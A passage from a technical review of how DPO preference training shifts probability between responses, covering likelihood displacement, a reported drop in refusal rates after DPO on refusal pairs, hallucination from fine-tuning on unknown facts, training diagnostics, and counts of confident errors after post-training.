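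The outcome is different if "Yes" is the rejected token, because the difference between the rows is then (4, −2), which includes the negative-answer coordinate. Moving the hidden vector the same distance, 0.2, in that direction raises the probability of "No" from 0.472 to 0.552 and lowers that of "Yes" to 0.151.

Real output matrices show a similar cancellation. Razin and colleagues split w⁺ − w⁻ into a part along the chosen token's row and a part perpendicular to it. For "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B, the lengths were 0.16 and 3.14, so almost none of the update's direction was specific to "No". Since the rows tend to encode meaning, the perpendicular part can make tokens with unrelated or opposite meanings more likely. But its length alone doesn't predict harm, because it was the longer part for all six pairs in the experiment, including "Yes" over "No", where no word with a different meaning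 became notably more likely.

### Longer responses and other pairs

A third theorem covers responses of many tokens by including the hidden vectors at every position. It takes the inner product of each hidden vector from the chosen response with each one from the rejected response, and multiplies it by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions at those positions. Across three models and two datasets, more than 69% of the coefficients were positive on average. When a coefficient is positive, overlap between the two responses tends to lower the chosen response's probability, while overlap among the chosen response's own positions tends to raise it. Razin and colleagues use this result to define a similarity score, CHES, that identifies pairs where the chosen response is at risk of losing probability.

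The theory explains much less about where the probability goes. It gives a formula for how much probability any given long response gains, but the coefficients have no typical sign, and Razin and colleagues could not describe in general what kinds of response gain probability. This is a serious gap for understanding hallucination, because the harm depends on what those responses state.

Training on one pair can also lower the probability of another pair's chosen response. Razin and colleagues derive two ways in which training on a pair for prompt B can make prompt A's chosen token less likely. Both apply when the two prompts' hidden vectors point in broadly the same direction, as they did for every pair of Persona prompts tested. In the first, A's chosen token is B's rejected token. In the second, A's chosen token doesn't appear in B's pair, and B's chosen token is already more likely than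 B's rejected token as an answer to A. In the second case, some of the probability moves to B's chosen token, so the answer to one question can become more likely as an answer to another.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, emphasize these interactions more. They found that one gradient step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, but one step on a whole dataset made many chosen responses less likely. They attribute the decrease partly to correlations in meaning between responses, which let an update for one response affect another.

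Their single-pair result may be compatible with that of Razin and colleagues, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two experiments cover different stretches of training. In most of the one-token runs, the chosen token's probability also rose during the first few steps, then fell by more later. A single-step experiment can't show whether the rise would have lasted.

### Refusals that turned into compliance

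The clearest change in behaviour comes from an experiment in which Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. They used 435 of the 450 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, leaving out 15 that lacked suitable human-labelled responses. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen response. Otherwise, a reward model picked between them. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of cases both responses were refusals.

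They then ran one pass of DPO on 85% of the requests.

| | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate before DPO | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| Refusal rate after DPO | 54.8% | 33.4% |
| Average change in chosen log-probability | −59.2 | −48.1 |

Refusal rates dropped by similar amounts on the held-out requests. In one example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had twice refused to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. DPO training then used one of those refusals as the chosen response and the other as the rejected one, and afterward the model wrote the email. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

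Further runs support similarity as the cause. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of two non-refusals. Razin and colleagues also built pairs in which a refusal was always chosen over a non-refusal, using human-labelled responses from many other models. With these pairs, the log-probability of the chosen responses rose by 54.6 in Gemma and 24.9 in Llama, and the refusal rate did not drop. This comparison is not clean, because it used a fifth of the main runs' learning rate. The main runs used the highest rate at which training stayed stable, so their falls may be larger than a developer using a lower rate would see.

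The harmful pairs were on-policy, meaning both responses were sampled from the model. Sampling this way avoids very unlikely rejected responses, which cause the strongest squeezing. But when the model already responds in a consistent way, it tends to produce two versions of the same answer, so the pairs can be too similar.

The size of the fall in the chosen responses' probability was a poor measure of the harm. When Razin and colleagues kept only the least similar pairs, the chosen responses still lost 45.7 units in Gemma and 27.7 in Llama, but refusal rates rose. Presumably the lost probability went mostly to other refusals.

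### A loss with degenerate optima

The formulas above describe one moment of training. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyse which models minimise the DPO loss. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for each response. The loss then approaches its minimum when every rejected response has a probability of zero and every chosen response has any probability above zero. A chosen response could have a probability of one in a billion, with nearly all the remaining probability on text that never appeared in the data.

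Raising β doesn't help, because it affects how fast training approaches such a solution but not which solutions are optimal. Fisch and colleagues describe this as a form of overfitting. An overfitted model normally reproduces its training examples too closely, but this one might almost never produce the good responses it trained on.

Kim and colleagues show why the loss allows the chosen response to lose probability. A model that minimises the loss will still minimise it if we multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a prompt by the same constant and spread the remaining probability over other responses in any way. For example, a chosen response at 0.6 and a rejected one at 0.0001 could drop to 0.0006 and 0.0000001. The margin and the loss would stay the same, but more than 99.9% of the probability would now be on responses outside the data.

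Fisch and colleagues illustrate where the probability might go with a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order and gives each word one score. Suppose the chosen response is "the capital is Canberra" and the rejected one is "the capital is Sydney". The three shared words cancel out, so training raises only the score of "Canberra" and lowers only that of "Sydney". If "Canberra" reaches a score of u while the shared words stay at 0, the probability of the whole chosen sentence is at most e⁻³ᵘ, which is about 0.0001 when u is 3. Probability moves to "Canberra Canberra Canberra Canberra". The more similar the chosen response is to the rejected one, the faster its probability falls. Real language models track word order, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict their actual output.

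*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the drift penalty in the older objective behind DPO. For each response, the penalty depends on t log t, where t is the response's new probability divided by its reference probability. This expression is smallest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, not at t = 1. The older objective applies the penalty to every possible response, and since their probabilities must sum to 1, they can't all fall to 0.37 of their starting values.

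Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalises drift from the reference model only on responses in the data. When each prompt has only two responses, some response outside the data is likely to have a reward at least as high as theirs. In that case, every optimal solution of the objective gives the chosen and rejected responses at most 0.37 times their reference probabilities. This guarantees a fall of only one unit of log-probability, while the refusal experiment produced falls of around 50, so the proof explains why the probabilities fall but not why they fall so far.

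These results show that the DPO loss allows bad solutions, but not that training reaches them, since developers normally stop long before the loss gets near its minimum. Real models also share parameters between responses, which can make the outcome better or worse than the theory predicts. Fisch and colleagues reply that their assumptions are more realistic than they look, because datasets usually have only one label per pair while models have billions of parameters.

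### True and nearly true answers

None of these experiments measured hallucination, but the mechanism could apply to facts, because a true answer and a nearly true one are very similar. Suppose the chosen response is "Einstein was born in 1879" and the rejected one is "Einstein was born in 1878". If each year is a single token, the text before it is identical and cancels in the reward margin. DPO then compares two tokens in the same context, as in the one-token experiments, and those tokens probably have similar rows in the output matrix. The part of the update representing "a year in the 1870s" would largely cancel, and the remaining part could raise the probability of a different token.

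If that token is another year, the model has become more likely to state a falsehood, but the displacement is benign if the token is "March", as in "March 1879". Razin and colleagues point out that in mathematics, where few responses are correct, almost any displacement is catastrophic. They suggest this may be why earlier papers found lower mathematics scores after DPO. The same reasoning applies to questions with a single short answer, but less to explanations, which can state a fact in many ways.

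The risk also depends on how likely the false answers are to begin with. If a token with a probability of one in a million gains 5 units of log-probability, its probability rises to only about 0.00015. In the refusal experiment, the harmful alternative was already common, since the models complied with roughly a fifth to a quarter of the requests before DPO. By analogy, the facts most at risk would be those on which the model already sometimes gives a particular wrong answer.

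## How training on chosen responses can teach a model to invent

Raising the probability of a chosen response can also lead a model to produce false statements. It raises the probability of other responses that the model represents in a similar way, including answers to different questions. It can also teach the model new facts, and learning them can make it less accurate on facts it already knew. The experiments behind these findings used SFT or reinforcement learning, but they are still relevant to DPO because each DPO step includes an SFT step on the chosen response, scaled by β(1 − a).

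### Answers that carry over between questions

Ren and Sutherland use handwritten digits to illustrate how training on one example affects others. Training a classifier to label a picture of a 4 correctly also raises the probability it gives to "4" for pictures of a 9, because the two digits look alike. In a language model, an SFT step on one response raises the probability of another by an amount that grows with the remaining prediction error on the trained response and with the similarity between the two responses' gradients. Because probabilities sum to 1, the same step lowers the probability of dissimilar responses.

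Both effects appeared in their SFT runs. Rephrasings of the chosen response, and even the rejected response, became slightly more likely at first. As the model fitted the chosen response, the error shrank, so training did less to raise the probability of similar responses, and they became less likely again. Scrambled words became less likely from the start.

The probability of answering question A with the chosen response to question B kept rising throughout SFT, though more slowly than that of A's own answer. Training on A's answer raises it a little, and training on B's example raises it further, because it makes the same words more likely after a different prompt. By contrast, the probability of a chosen response from the test set, which the model never trained on, rose and then fell.

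Ren uses this to explain an invented function name. A user asks for Python code that computes the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, with the scikit-learn library. The model's code imports sklearn.metrics.fscore, which doesn't exist. Forum posts and tutorials may well mention "fscore" casually next to the library's name, and the model reuses the phrase in code that has to run. Ren expects this carry-over to be strongest between prompts on similar topics.

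Ren calls this explanation hypothetical and limits it to one type of hallucination. The experiment doesn't show a model producing such an error. The average log-probability of the mismatched answers peaked at about −130, so the model would almost never write one out in full. Any false statement would have to come from a shorter phrase or fact, which Ren and Sutherland did not measure separately.

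They also found that the models treated all responses written by ChatGPT as very similar, whatever their content. If a single stronger model writes all the chosen responses in a dataset, carry-over between questions may therefore be greater.

### Facts the model does not know

A second problem arises when the chosen response contains a fact the model could not have produced. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions built from Wikidata. Before training, they collected 170 of the model's answers to each question under varied prompts, and counted a fact as unknown if none was correct.

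The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best validation accuracy, after 5 to 10 passes, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. With longer training, accuracy fell. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% on the test questions at the early stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes. Over the same period, its accuracy on questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

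Across all runs, test accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for every tenth of the dataset that consisted of unknown facts the model had learned, and rose by about 0.7 points for every tenth that consisted of known facts it had learned. On types of question absent from training, accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for every tenth that consisted of unknown facts the model had learned.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that training on unfamiliar examples teaches a model to answer questions it doesn't know with a "blind guess", the response that would do best on average over all the unfamiliar examples. To test this, they trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions and changed only the labels of the unfamiliar ones, so that the answer was always B or C. The model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions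 moved towards an even split between B and C, while it still favoured the correct letter on familiar ones.

The same pattern appeared in reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice questions with four options, where a correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3, a random guess earned −1.75 on average. The model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also earned −3, and increasingly abstained when abstaining earned 0.

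The mix of known and unknown facts in the training data also matters. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major, and taught a small Qwen model the biographies of 2,000 of them. They then ran SFT with questions about all four attributes, but the questions about one attribute covered only people the model hadn't learned about. Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people the model had learned about. A small number of unknown facts did more harm when the data contained no known facts of the same kind.

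### Forgetting through similar names

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, treat these errors as forgetting. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on known facts held out of the training data. Accuracy on these facts peaked at 93% in the first one or two passes, while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts.

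| Training | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| SFT of the feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| SFT of the attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | within 1.5 points of standard SFT | about 91% |

The table includes two remedies. Training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, lets the model learn the question format but almost none of the new facts. Self-distillation lets the model learn the new facts with much less forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues first train on known facts for one pass and freeze a copy of the model, then continue training on all the data with a penalty for any difference between the model's next-token probabilities and the frozen copy's. Penalizing changes to the weights did not work nearly as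 well, leaving accuracy on held-out facts between 78% and 84%.

Both remedies also helped in training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on held-out facts was 82.0% before training and 79.5% after standard SFT, compared with 85.2% after self-distillation and 86.0% after attention-only training. Self-distillation did not reduce response quality as rated by a judge model, while attention-only training reduced it modestly.

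To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, the name-like places cost 39 points of accuracy on held-out facts, while the random identifiers cost at most 4. With 10,000 facts, they also tried names in between:

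| Invented name | Similarity to real cities inside the model | Accuracy lost on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Mostly random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Some random pieces | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Pieces of real names only | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

If the model had simply run out of room for facts, random identifiers should have done as much damage as names. Kaplan and colleagues instead propose interference, and they describe it with a simplified model of memory. Let k_j be the vector that represents the new subject and k_h the vector for a subject the model already knows. As before, w_z is the output-matrix row for answer z and w̄ is the probability-weighted average row. If a is the new subject's answer and η is the learning rate, one training step changes the known subject's logits as follows:

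change in the logit of answer z = η [w_z·(w_a − w̄)] (k_j·k_h)

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between the two cities' vectors. A random identifier's vector overlaps little with Milan's, so learning a fact about the identifier has little effect on the answer for Milan. The formula treats the subjects' vectors as fixed, and it predicts which facts the model is most likely to forget, but not how many.

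Dang and colleagues' results also suggest that surface similarity matters. Training on unknown facts did much more damage to tasks with similar wording but a different meaning (16.6 points) than to tasks with different wording but the same meaning (6.7 points). They attribute the errors to the model attending less to the person's name in the question. The model forgot less when they penalised changes in the attention layers' outputs.

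### Does an unknown answer teach guessing?

The early-stopping result counts against the simplest version of a common explanation for these findings, which is that chosen answers beyond the model's knowledge teach it to guess. The model should be able to pick up a habit of guessing without first memorising the unknown facts, but Gekhman and colleagues found little harm until it had learned them. Kaplan and colleagues argue that their random identifiers also count against this explanation, because every example rewarded an answer the model could not have known, yet the model forgot almost nothing.

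The identifier result is less decisive than it looks, because a model could learn to guess about strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee" without applying the habit to ordinary city names. The test also used only questions that the model could originally answer, so it provides little evidence about questions the model could never answer. Kang and colleagues tested those questions directly and found that the training labels clearly shaped the model's guesses. The evidence therefore supports two separate effects. Training on unknown answers influences what a model says when it has no answer, and interference makes it lose answers it had.

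Training a model to abstain can reduce wrong guesses. Gekhman and colleagues used a dataset in which the model didn't know the answers to half the questions, and replaced those answers with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. A model trained on the original answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. Training on abstentions therefore lowered wrong answers from 57.0% to about 22.4% of all test questions, but it also lowered correct answers from 43.0% to about 36.3%. After 50 passes through the training data, the model trained to abstain still got 61.8% of the questions it answered right, while the other model's accuracy had dropped to 38.8%.

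For a model to learn when to abstain, the "I don't know" labels have to be on questions that are unfamiliar to it. When Kang and colleagues gave the same number of these labels to randomly chosen questions, the model abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

Training on known facts helps too, especially facts the model recalls less reliably. Gekhman and colleagues got their highest accuracy, 43.6%, by training on facts that the original model got right only some of the time, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts and then on known ones, which made up 20% of the data. Accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and was higher than when they shuffled the same examples together. Accuracy also recovered on kinds of facts that the final examples did not cover, so the gain did not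 come only from repeating the right answers.

### False statements inside rewarded answers

A model can also learn false statements that it wrote itself. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studies this in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The model writes several attempts at each question, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The reward depends only on the final answer, so training raises the probability of everything in a correct attempt, including any false statements in its reasoning.

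Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models, each with 4 to 30 billion total parameters, on two sets of 3,609 questions, one about stories and one on general trivia. GPT-4.1-mini picked a false statement from a correct attempt at each question and wrote a multiple-choice question with that statement as one of four options. Atmakuru and Goyal compared how often the trained model chose the false statement just before the relevant training update and at later checkpoints. For comparison, they did the same with false statements the models made about questions outside the training set.

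The share of false statements that the models chose rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points for rewarded attempts and 0.17 points for the comparison set. The rise was just as large when the model had retracted the statement later in its reasoning. The rise was larger for hard questions, probably because GRPO scales rewards within each group of attempts. In a group of eight, a single correct attempt gets a weight of about 2.6, but if seven are correct, each gets about 0.4.

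After the update, the models chose "None of the above" 7.23 points less often when it was an option. A small penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced the original effect by only 0.52 points, and the effect remained after a second pass through the data.

Atmakuru and Goyal note that choosing a false statement from a list is different from generating it without the list. However, the statement's log-probability also rose sharply after the update. The comparison set's questions never appeared in training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of rewarding a particular statement from the effect of training on the question at all. False statements from unrewarded attempts at the same questions would have been a closer comparison.

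They suggest checking the reasoning as well as the answer, but this takes a lot of resources, and penalising every false statement might make the model less likely to try out ideas and correct itself. Self-distillation is unlikely to solve this problem, because it protects old facts but lets the model learn new ones almost as fast as before, probably including false ones.

### Why this matters for preference training

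None of these hallucination results comes from DPO. Gekhman and colleagues say their findings may apply to it but leave the question for later work. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, answers to other questions became less likely, as did every other kind of response they tracked, so the steady rise seen in SFT did not continue.

Even so, DPO usually starts from a model that has been through SFT, and that model may already have lost or misplaced some facts. DPO doesn't train the model to correct these errors unless a preference pair happens to target them, and squeezing could make a wrong answer more likely if it has become the model's top answer.

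Interference could also occur during DPO. For a pair of one-word answers, the average row w̄ cancels, and the bracket in the memory formula becomes β(1 − a) w_z·(w⁺ − w⁻). A pair that prefers "Greece" to "Italy" for Bergadena would then also push the model's answer for Milan towards "Greece" and away from "Italy". This is an extrapolation, since Kaplan and colleagues tested only SFT.

The chosen responses often contain information that the model in training lacks. For example, *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) recommends using, as chosen responses, image descriptions that ChatGPT refined or GPT-4V labelled. These may match the image well but still contain details that a smaller model cannot make out. *HII-DPO* (2026) instead has the model in training write both the chosen and rejected responses, so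 that the pairs stay within what it already produces.

DPO may be slow to learn from responses the model finds unlikely, which would limit the harm. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) argues that the low probability of these responses drives the update weight towards zero. The weight starts at β/2 for every pair, but it can shrink long before such a response becomes likely. For example, if β is 0.1 and the chosen response's log-probability rises from −200 to −160 while the rejected one's stays the same, the margin is already 4 and the weight has fallen to about 1/28 of its starting value.

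The paper's remedy is to run SFT on the dataset's reference answers and on GPT-4V-corrected versions of the model's own responses before starting DPO. The corrections change as little as possible, which should keep most of the text familiar to the model. But it was during SFT that unknown facts led to hallucination, and the same concern applies to remedies that add a likelihood term to the DPO loss.

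Sampling both responses from the model avoids most unfamiliar facts, but the responses can still contain false claims. If a false sentence appears only in the chosen response, DPO pushes up the probability of every token in it, much as GRPO does with a rewarded attempt. If both responses begin with the same false sentence, its contributions to the margin cancel, so the pair does nothing to correct it.

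## Detecting the distortion and testing for hallucination

Developers can track likelihood displacement during training, because DPO computes the log-probabilities of both responses at every step. Those log-probabilities don't measure hallucination, so to find out whether it has increased, developers have to ask the model factual questions before and after training and check the answers.

### What to log during a run

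The loss and the reward margin alone can't reveal displacement. A useful log also contains:

- the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, recorded separately, for training pairs and for pairs kept out of training
- the share of chosen responses that have become less likely than they were at the start
- the entropy of the next-token predictions, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible tokens
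- the probability of the model's own likeliest output

Entropy is the sum of −p log p over all tokens, where p is each token's probability. It is 0 when one token has all the probability. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 for two tokens at 0.5 each and 0.20 for two tokens at 0.95 and 0.05.

One practical way to track the most likely output is to record the probability of the top token at each position of a chosen response, as Ren and Sutherland did. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed those logits for the loss. The other is to have the model answer a fixed set of factual questions, always taking the most likely token, and record how probable its answers are. This is slower, but it measures text that a user might see.

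*ACPO* (2026), a paper on models for images and text, includes a typical set of DPO curves. They show each response's reward, which is β times the change in its log-probability since the start of training. The chosen responses' reward rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while the rejected responses' reward fell to −25. The margin of about 27 looks healthy, and the chosen responses were still more likely than at the start. Detecting the decline therefore requires comparing the chosen responses' reward with its earlier peak as well as with its starting value.

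Averages can hide displacement in individual pairs, and displacement rarely reverses by itself. Pipano and colleagues followed each chosen response through four passes of DPO. Of those that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three. In their setting, a developer could therefore use the first pass to identify the chosen responses whose probability would keep falling, and inspect them before starting the second.

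A margin that levels off is not a reliable sign that training has finished. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) attributes the flattening to weaker gradients, random variation between batches that outweighs them, and a decaying learning rate. The margin would have kept growing with a higher learning rate or a longer run.

### Early warnings and when to stop

A falling chosen log-probability is not always a reason to stop training. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained the 7- and 35-billion-parameter versions of Cohere's Command R on two preference datasets. They used DPO and two related losses, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings for each and one pass through the data. They then used a reward model to compare each checkpoint's answers to 433 prompts with those of other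 models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, and estimated the checkpoint's win probability.

The best checkpoints had a moderate chosen log-probability, rather than the most likely chosen responses and the least likely rejected ones. Win probability rose and then fell as the chosen responses became more likely, and a curve with one bend fitted the results about 25% more closely than a straight line. Very large gaps between chosen and rejected responses coincided with worse answers, especially after 1,000 steps of DPO or IPO. Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit of a slightly lower chosen log-probability to more varied output. Answer length doesn't explain the pattern, since it didn't correlate significantly with the chosen log-probability.

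Factual questions gave a different result. On two sets of trivia questions, with 3,610 and 7,993 examples, models that gave the chosen responses a higher log-probability also matched the reference answers better. The trend was the same when GPT-4o judged the answers instead of a word-matching score. So the checkpoint with the best general answers may already have lost some factual accuracy. But these are correlations across runs, and they don't show that higher log-probabilities caused the better answers. A run that changed the model less could have preserved both. The scores also don't distinguish a false answer from a missing one.

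Shi and colleagues identify two warning signs, both based on the ten most likely next tokens. The first is a fall in their entropy after an initial rise. In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy rose as other tokens became about as likely as those in the chosen responses. It then fell, which suggests that tokens from outside the chosen responses had begun to dominate. The fall often began when win probability peaked. The second sign is a drop in the ten tokens' combined probability. This happened with the hinge loss, where entropy kept rising while probability shifted to tokens outside the top ten. The output became more random, and Shi and colleagues warn that such a model may switch languages mid-answer.

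The two signs correspond roughly to the two accounts of where lost probability goes. Falling entropy is what squeezing would produce, and a falling combined probability is what dispersal would produce. Shi and colleagues didn't test this connection, but it makes the curves easier to read:

| Pattern in the log | Likely meaning | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | Training works as intended | Continue, and test facts at saved checkpoints |
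| Both fall, chosen only slightly, entropy rises | Other wordings gain probability | Read samples to see whether the new wordings are as good |
| Both fall, entropy falls, the likeliest tokens gain | Squeezing | Stop, and check whether the likeliest answers are true |
| Both fall, the top ten tokens lose combined probability | Dispersal | Stop, and look for irrelevant or mixed-language text |
| Margin levels off | Weaker gradients | Don't treat it as a sign that training is complete |

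Entropy is hard to interpret without the chosen log-probability, because successful SFT also lowers entropy. If the starting model's predictions are already peaked, entropy may also fall from the first step, with no turning point to watch for. Measuring entropy before preference training can help. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), models with lower entropy after SFT did worse in the reinforcement learning that followed. The paper flags a checkpoint as risky if its average entropy is below 0.18, but it set this cutoff for one series of Qwen models and claims only that the ordering holds for others. It did not test DPO, but Ren and Sutherland found that longer SFT made responses lose probability faster under DPO, which is consistent with the paper's result.

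The loss on held-out pairs is a poor guide to when to stop training. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss did not have the highest win rate, and higher losses tended to go with better answers. Developers can score answers during training, as Shi and colleagues did throughout their runs, though this takes extra computing time. The 2026 paper is therefore too strong in concluding that early stopping is not an option because developers can't monitor the quality of answers during training.

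A workable rule is to save checkpoints often, treat the point where entropy changes direction as the likely limit for training, and compare the actual answers from checkpoints just before that point, including factual answers. The same caution applies to related losses, because *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation with DPO, IPO and a hinge-type loss in models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

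### Confident errors after post-training

These curves don't measure whether the answers are true. In the largest direct comparison, Huang and colleagues tested five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which asks about facts in Wikidata. The models always chose the most likely token, and a program checked their answers against every recorded name for the correct answer.

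The table shows the number of confident errors at the 0.95 threshold. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's counts, show the share of confident answers that were wrong.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Increase | Confident answers wrong, base | Confident answers wrong, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 times | 3.9% | 24.8% |
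| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 times | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 times | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 times | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 times | 3.7% | 23.5% |

The tuned models were also confident about more of their correct answers, so some increase in confident errors was to be expected. But the share of confident answers that were wrong also rose, from below 4% to between 10% and 26%, so high confidence became a much weaker sign that an answer was true. Two annotators checked 500 of these confident errors by hand and confirmed that 493 were false statements.

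The exact counts are less certain, because they differ between the paper's tables. In the main comparison, Qwen3-8B's confident errors rise from 50 before tuning to 1,768 after, but in a breakdown by dataset they rise from 92 to 924. The 35.4-fold increase is for Qwen3-8B in the first table and LLaMA-3-8B in the second. The tables also differ on whether the models became more accurate. Total errors for Mistral-7B rise by about a fifth in the main comparison and fall by almost a fifth in the breakdown. Different prompts might account for this, but the paper doesn't explain it. Confident errors increase at least tenfold for every pair in both sets of counts, so that finding is fairly safe. It isn't clear from the paper whether post-training raised the total number of errors.

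Part of the increase could come from the chat template, the markers that present a question to a tuned model as a turn in a conversation. Huang and colleagues therefore tested three tuned models without it:

| Model | Base | Tuned, with template | Tuned, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the template, the tuned models still made confident errors 4 to 14 times as often as the base models. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the models' weights account for most of the increase. Their counts support this only for Mistral-7B, and only barely, since 51% of its increase remained without the template, compared with 34% for Qwen3-8B and 15% for LLaMA-3-8B. The prompts also still differed, because the base models' prompts included an instruction to answer briefly and two worked examples,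 while the tuned models' prompts without the template contained only the question. Both the weights and the prompt matter, so a fair test has to use the same prompt for the base and tuned models.

Asking the same question several times misses many of these errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question with some randomness, 68.4% of the confident errors in Mistral-7B persisted with the same wrong answer. Agreement between samples separated true from false confident answers hardly better than chance. The entropy of the model's final prediction, which measures its uncertainty, did somewhat better. It was higher for a false answer than for a true one about 69% of the time for Mistral-7B and 73% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 50% for guessing.

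### How much of the rise comes from DPO

To separate the effect of DPO from that of the other post-training stages, Huang and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a series built on LLaMA-3.1-8B whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. The last stage is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. The shares in the third column are again calculated from the paper's percentages.

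| Stage | Confident errors | Confident answers wrong | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4.1% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 258 | 8.1% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 621 | 11.6% | 2.15 |
| After reinforcement learning | 852 | 13.5% | 1.94 |

SFT added 195 confident errors and DPO another 363. DPO also raised the share of questions that the model answered confidently and correctly from 13.3% to 21.3%. Much of DPO's effect was therefore a general increase in confidence, though confidence rose slightly more for errors than for correct answers. Answers stayed about three tokens long at every stage, which makes these checkpoints easier to compare than most.

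A second series, built on Mistral-7B, shows how much answer length can distort the measure. Its confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT and then rose to 655 after DPO, an apparent fiftyfold increase. But SFT had taught the model to answer in sentences of about ten tokens, and ordinary variation in words such as "official" pulled the average probability below the 0.95 threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, the SFT model had 1,473 confident errors and the base model 1,341. After DPO, answers were about 30 to 40 tokens long. A long answer can pass the threshold because its stock phrases are predictable, even if the model is less sure of the name or date.

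In more controlled runs, the effect of DPO was much smaller. Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs for one pass.

| DPO run | Confident errors |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,615 |
| UltraFeedback, β = 0.1 | 1,641 |
| UltraFeedback, β = 0.1, as reported in a second comparison | 1,630 |
| UltraFeedback, β = 0.05 | 1,701 |
| UltraFeedback, β = 0.2 | 1,595 |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF, β = 0.1 | 1,718 |

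Errors increased by under 2% at the default β, and the two reported counts for that setting differ by 11. Errors fell slightly with β at 0.2. However, this model had already been through instruction tuning, which may have done much of the damage before the experiment began. More passes raised the error count further, as the later test of a cap on the margin shows.

They also ran DPO on the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3. The model made 102 confident errors after one pass and 132 after two, a rise of 29%. This measures only the effect of the second pass, since there is no count from before DPO under the same test conditions. The stage-by-stage comparison lists 258 errors for the SFT checkpoint, but these were counted under different conditions. Using them as the starting point would misleadingly suggest that the first pass removed more than half of the errors.

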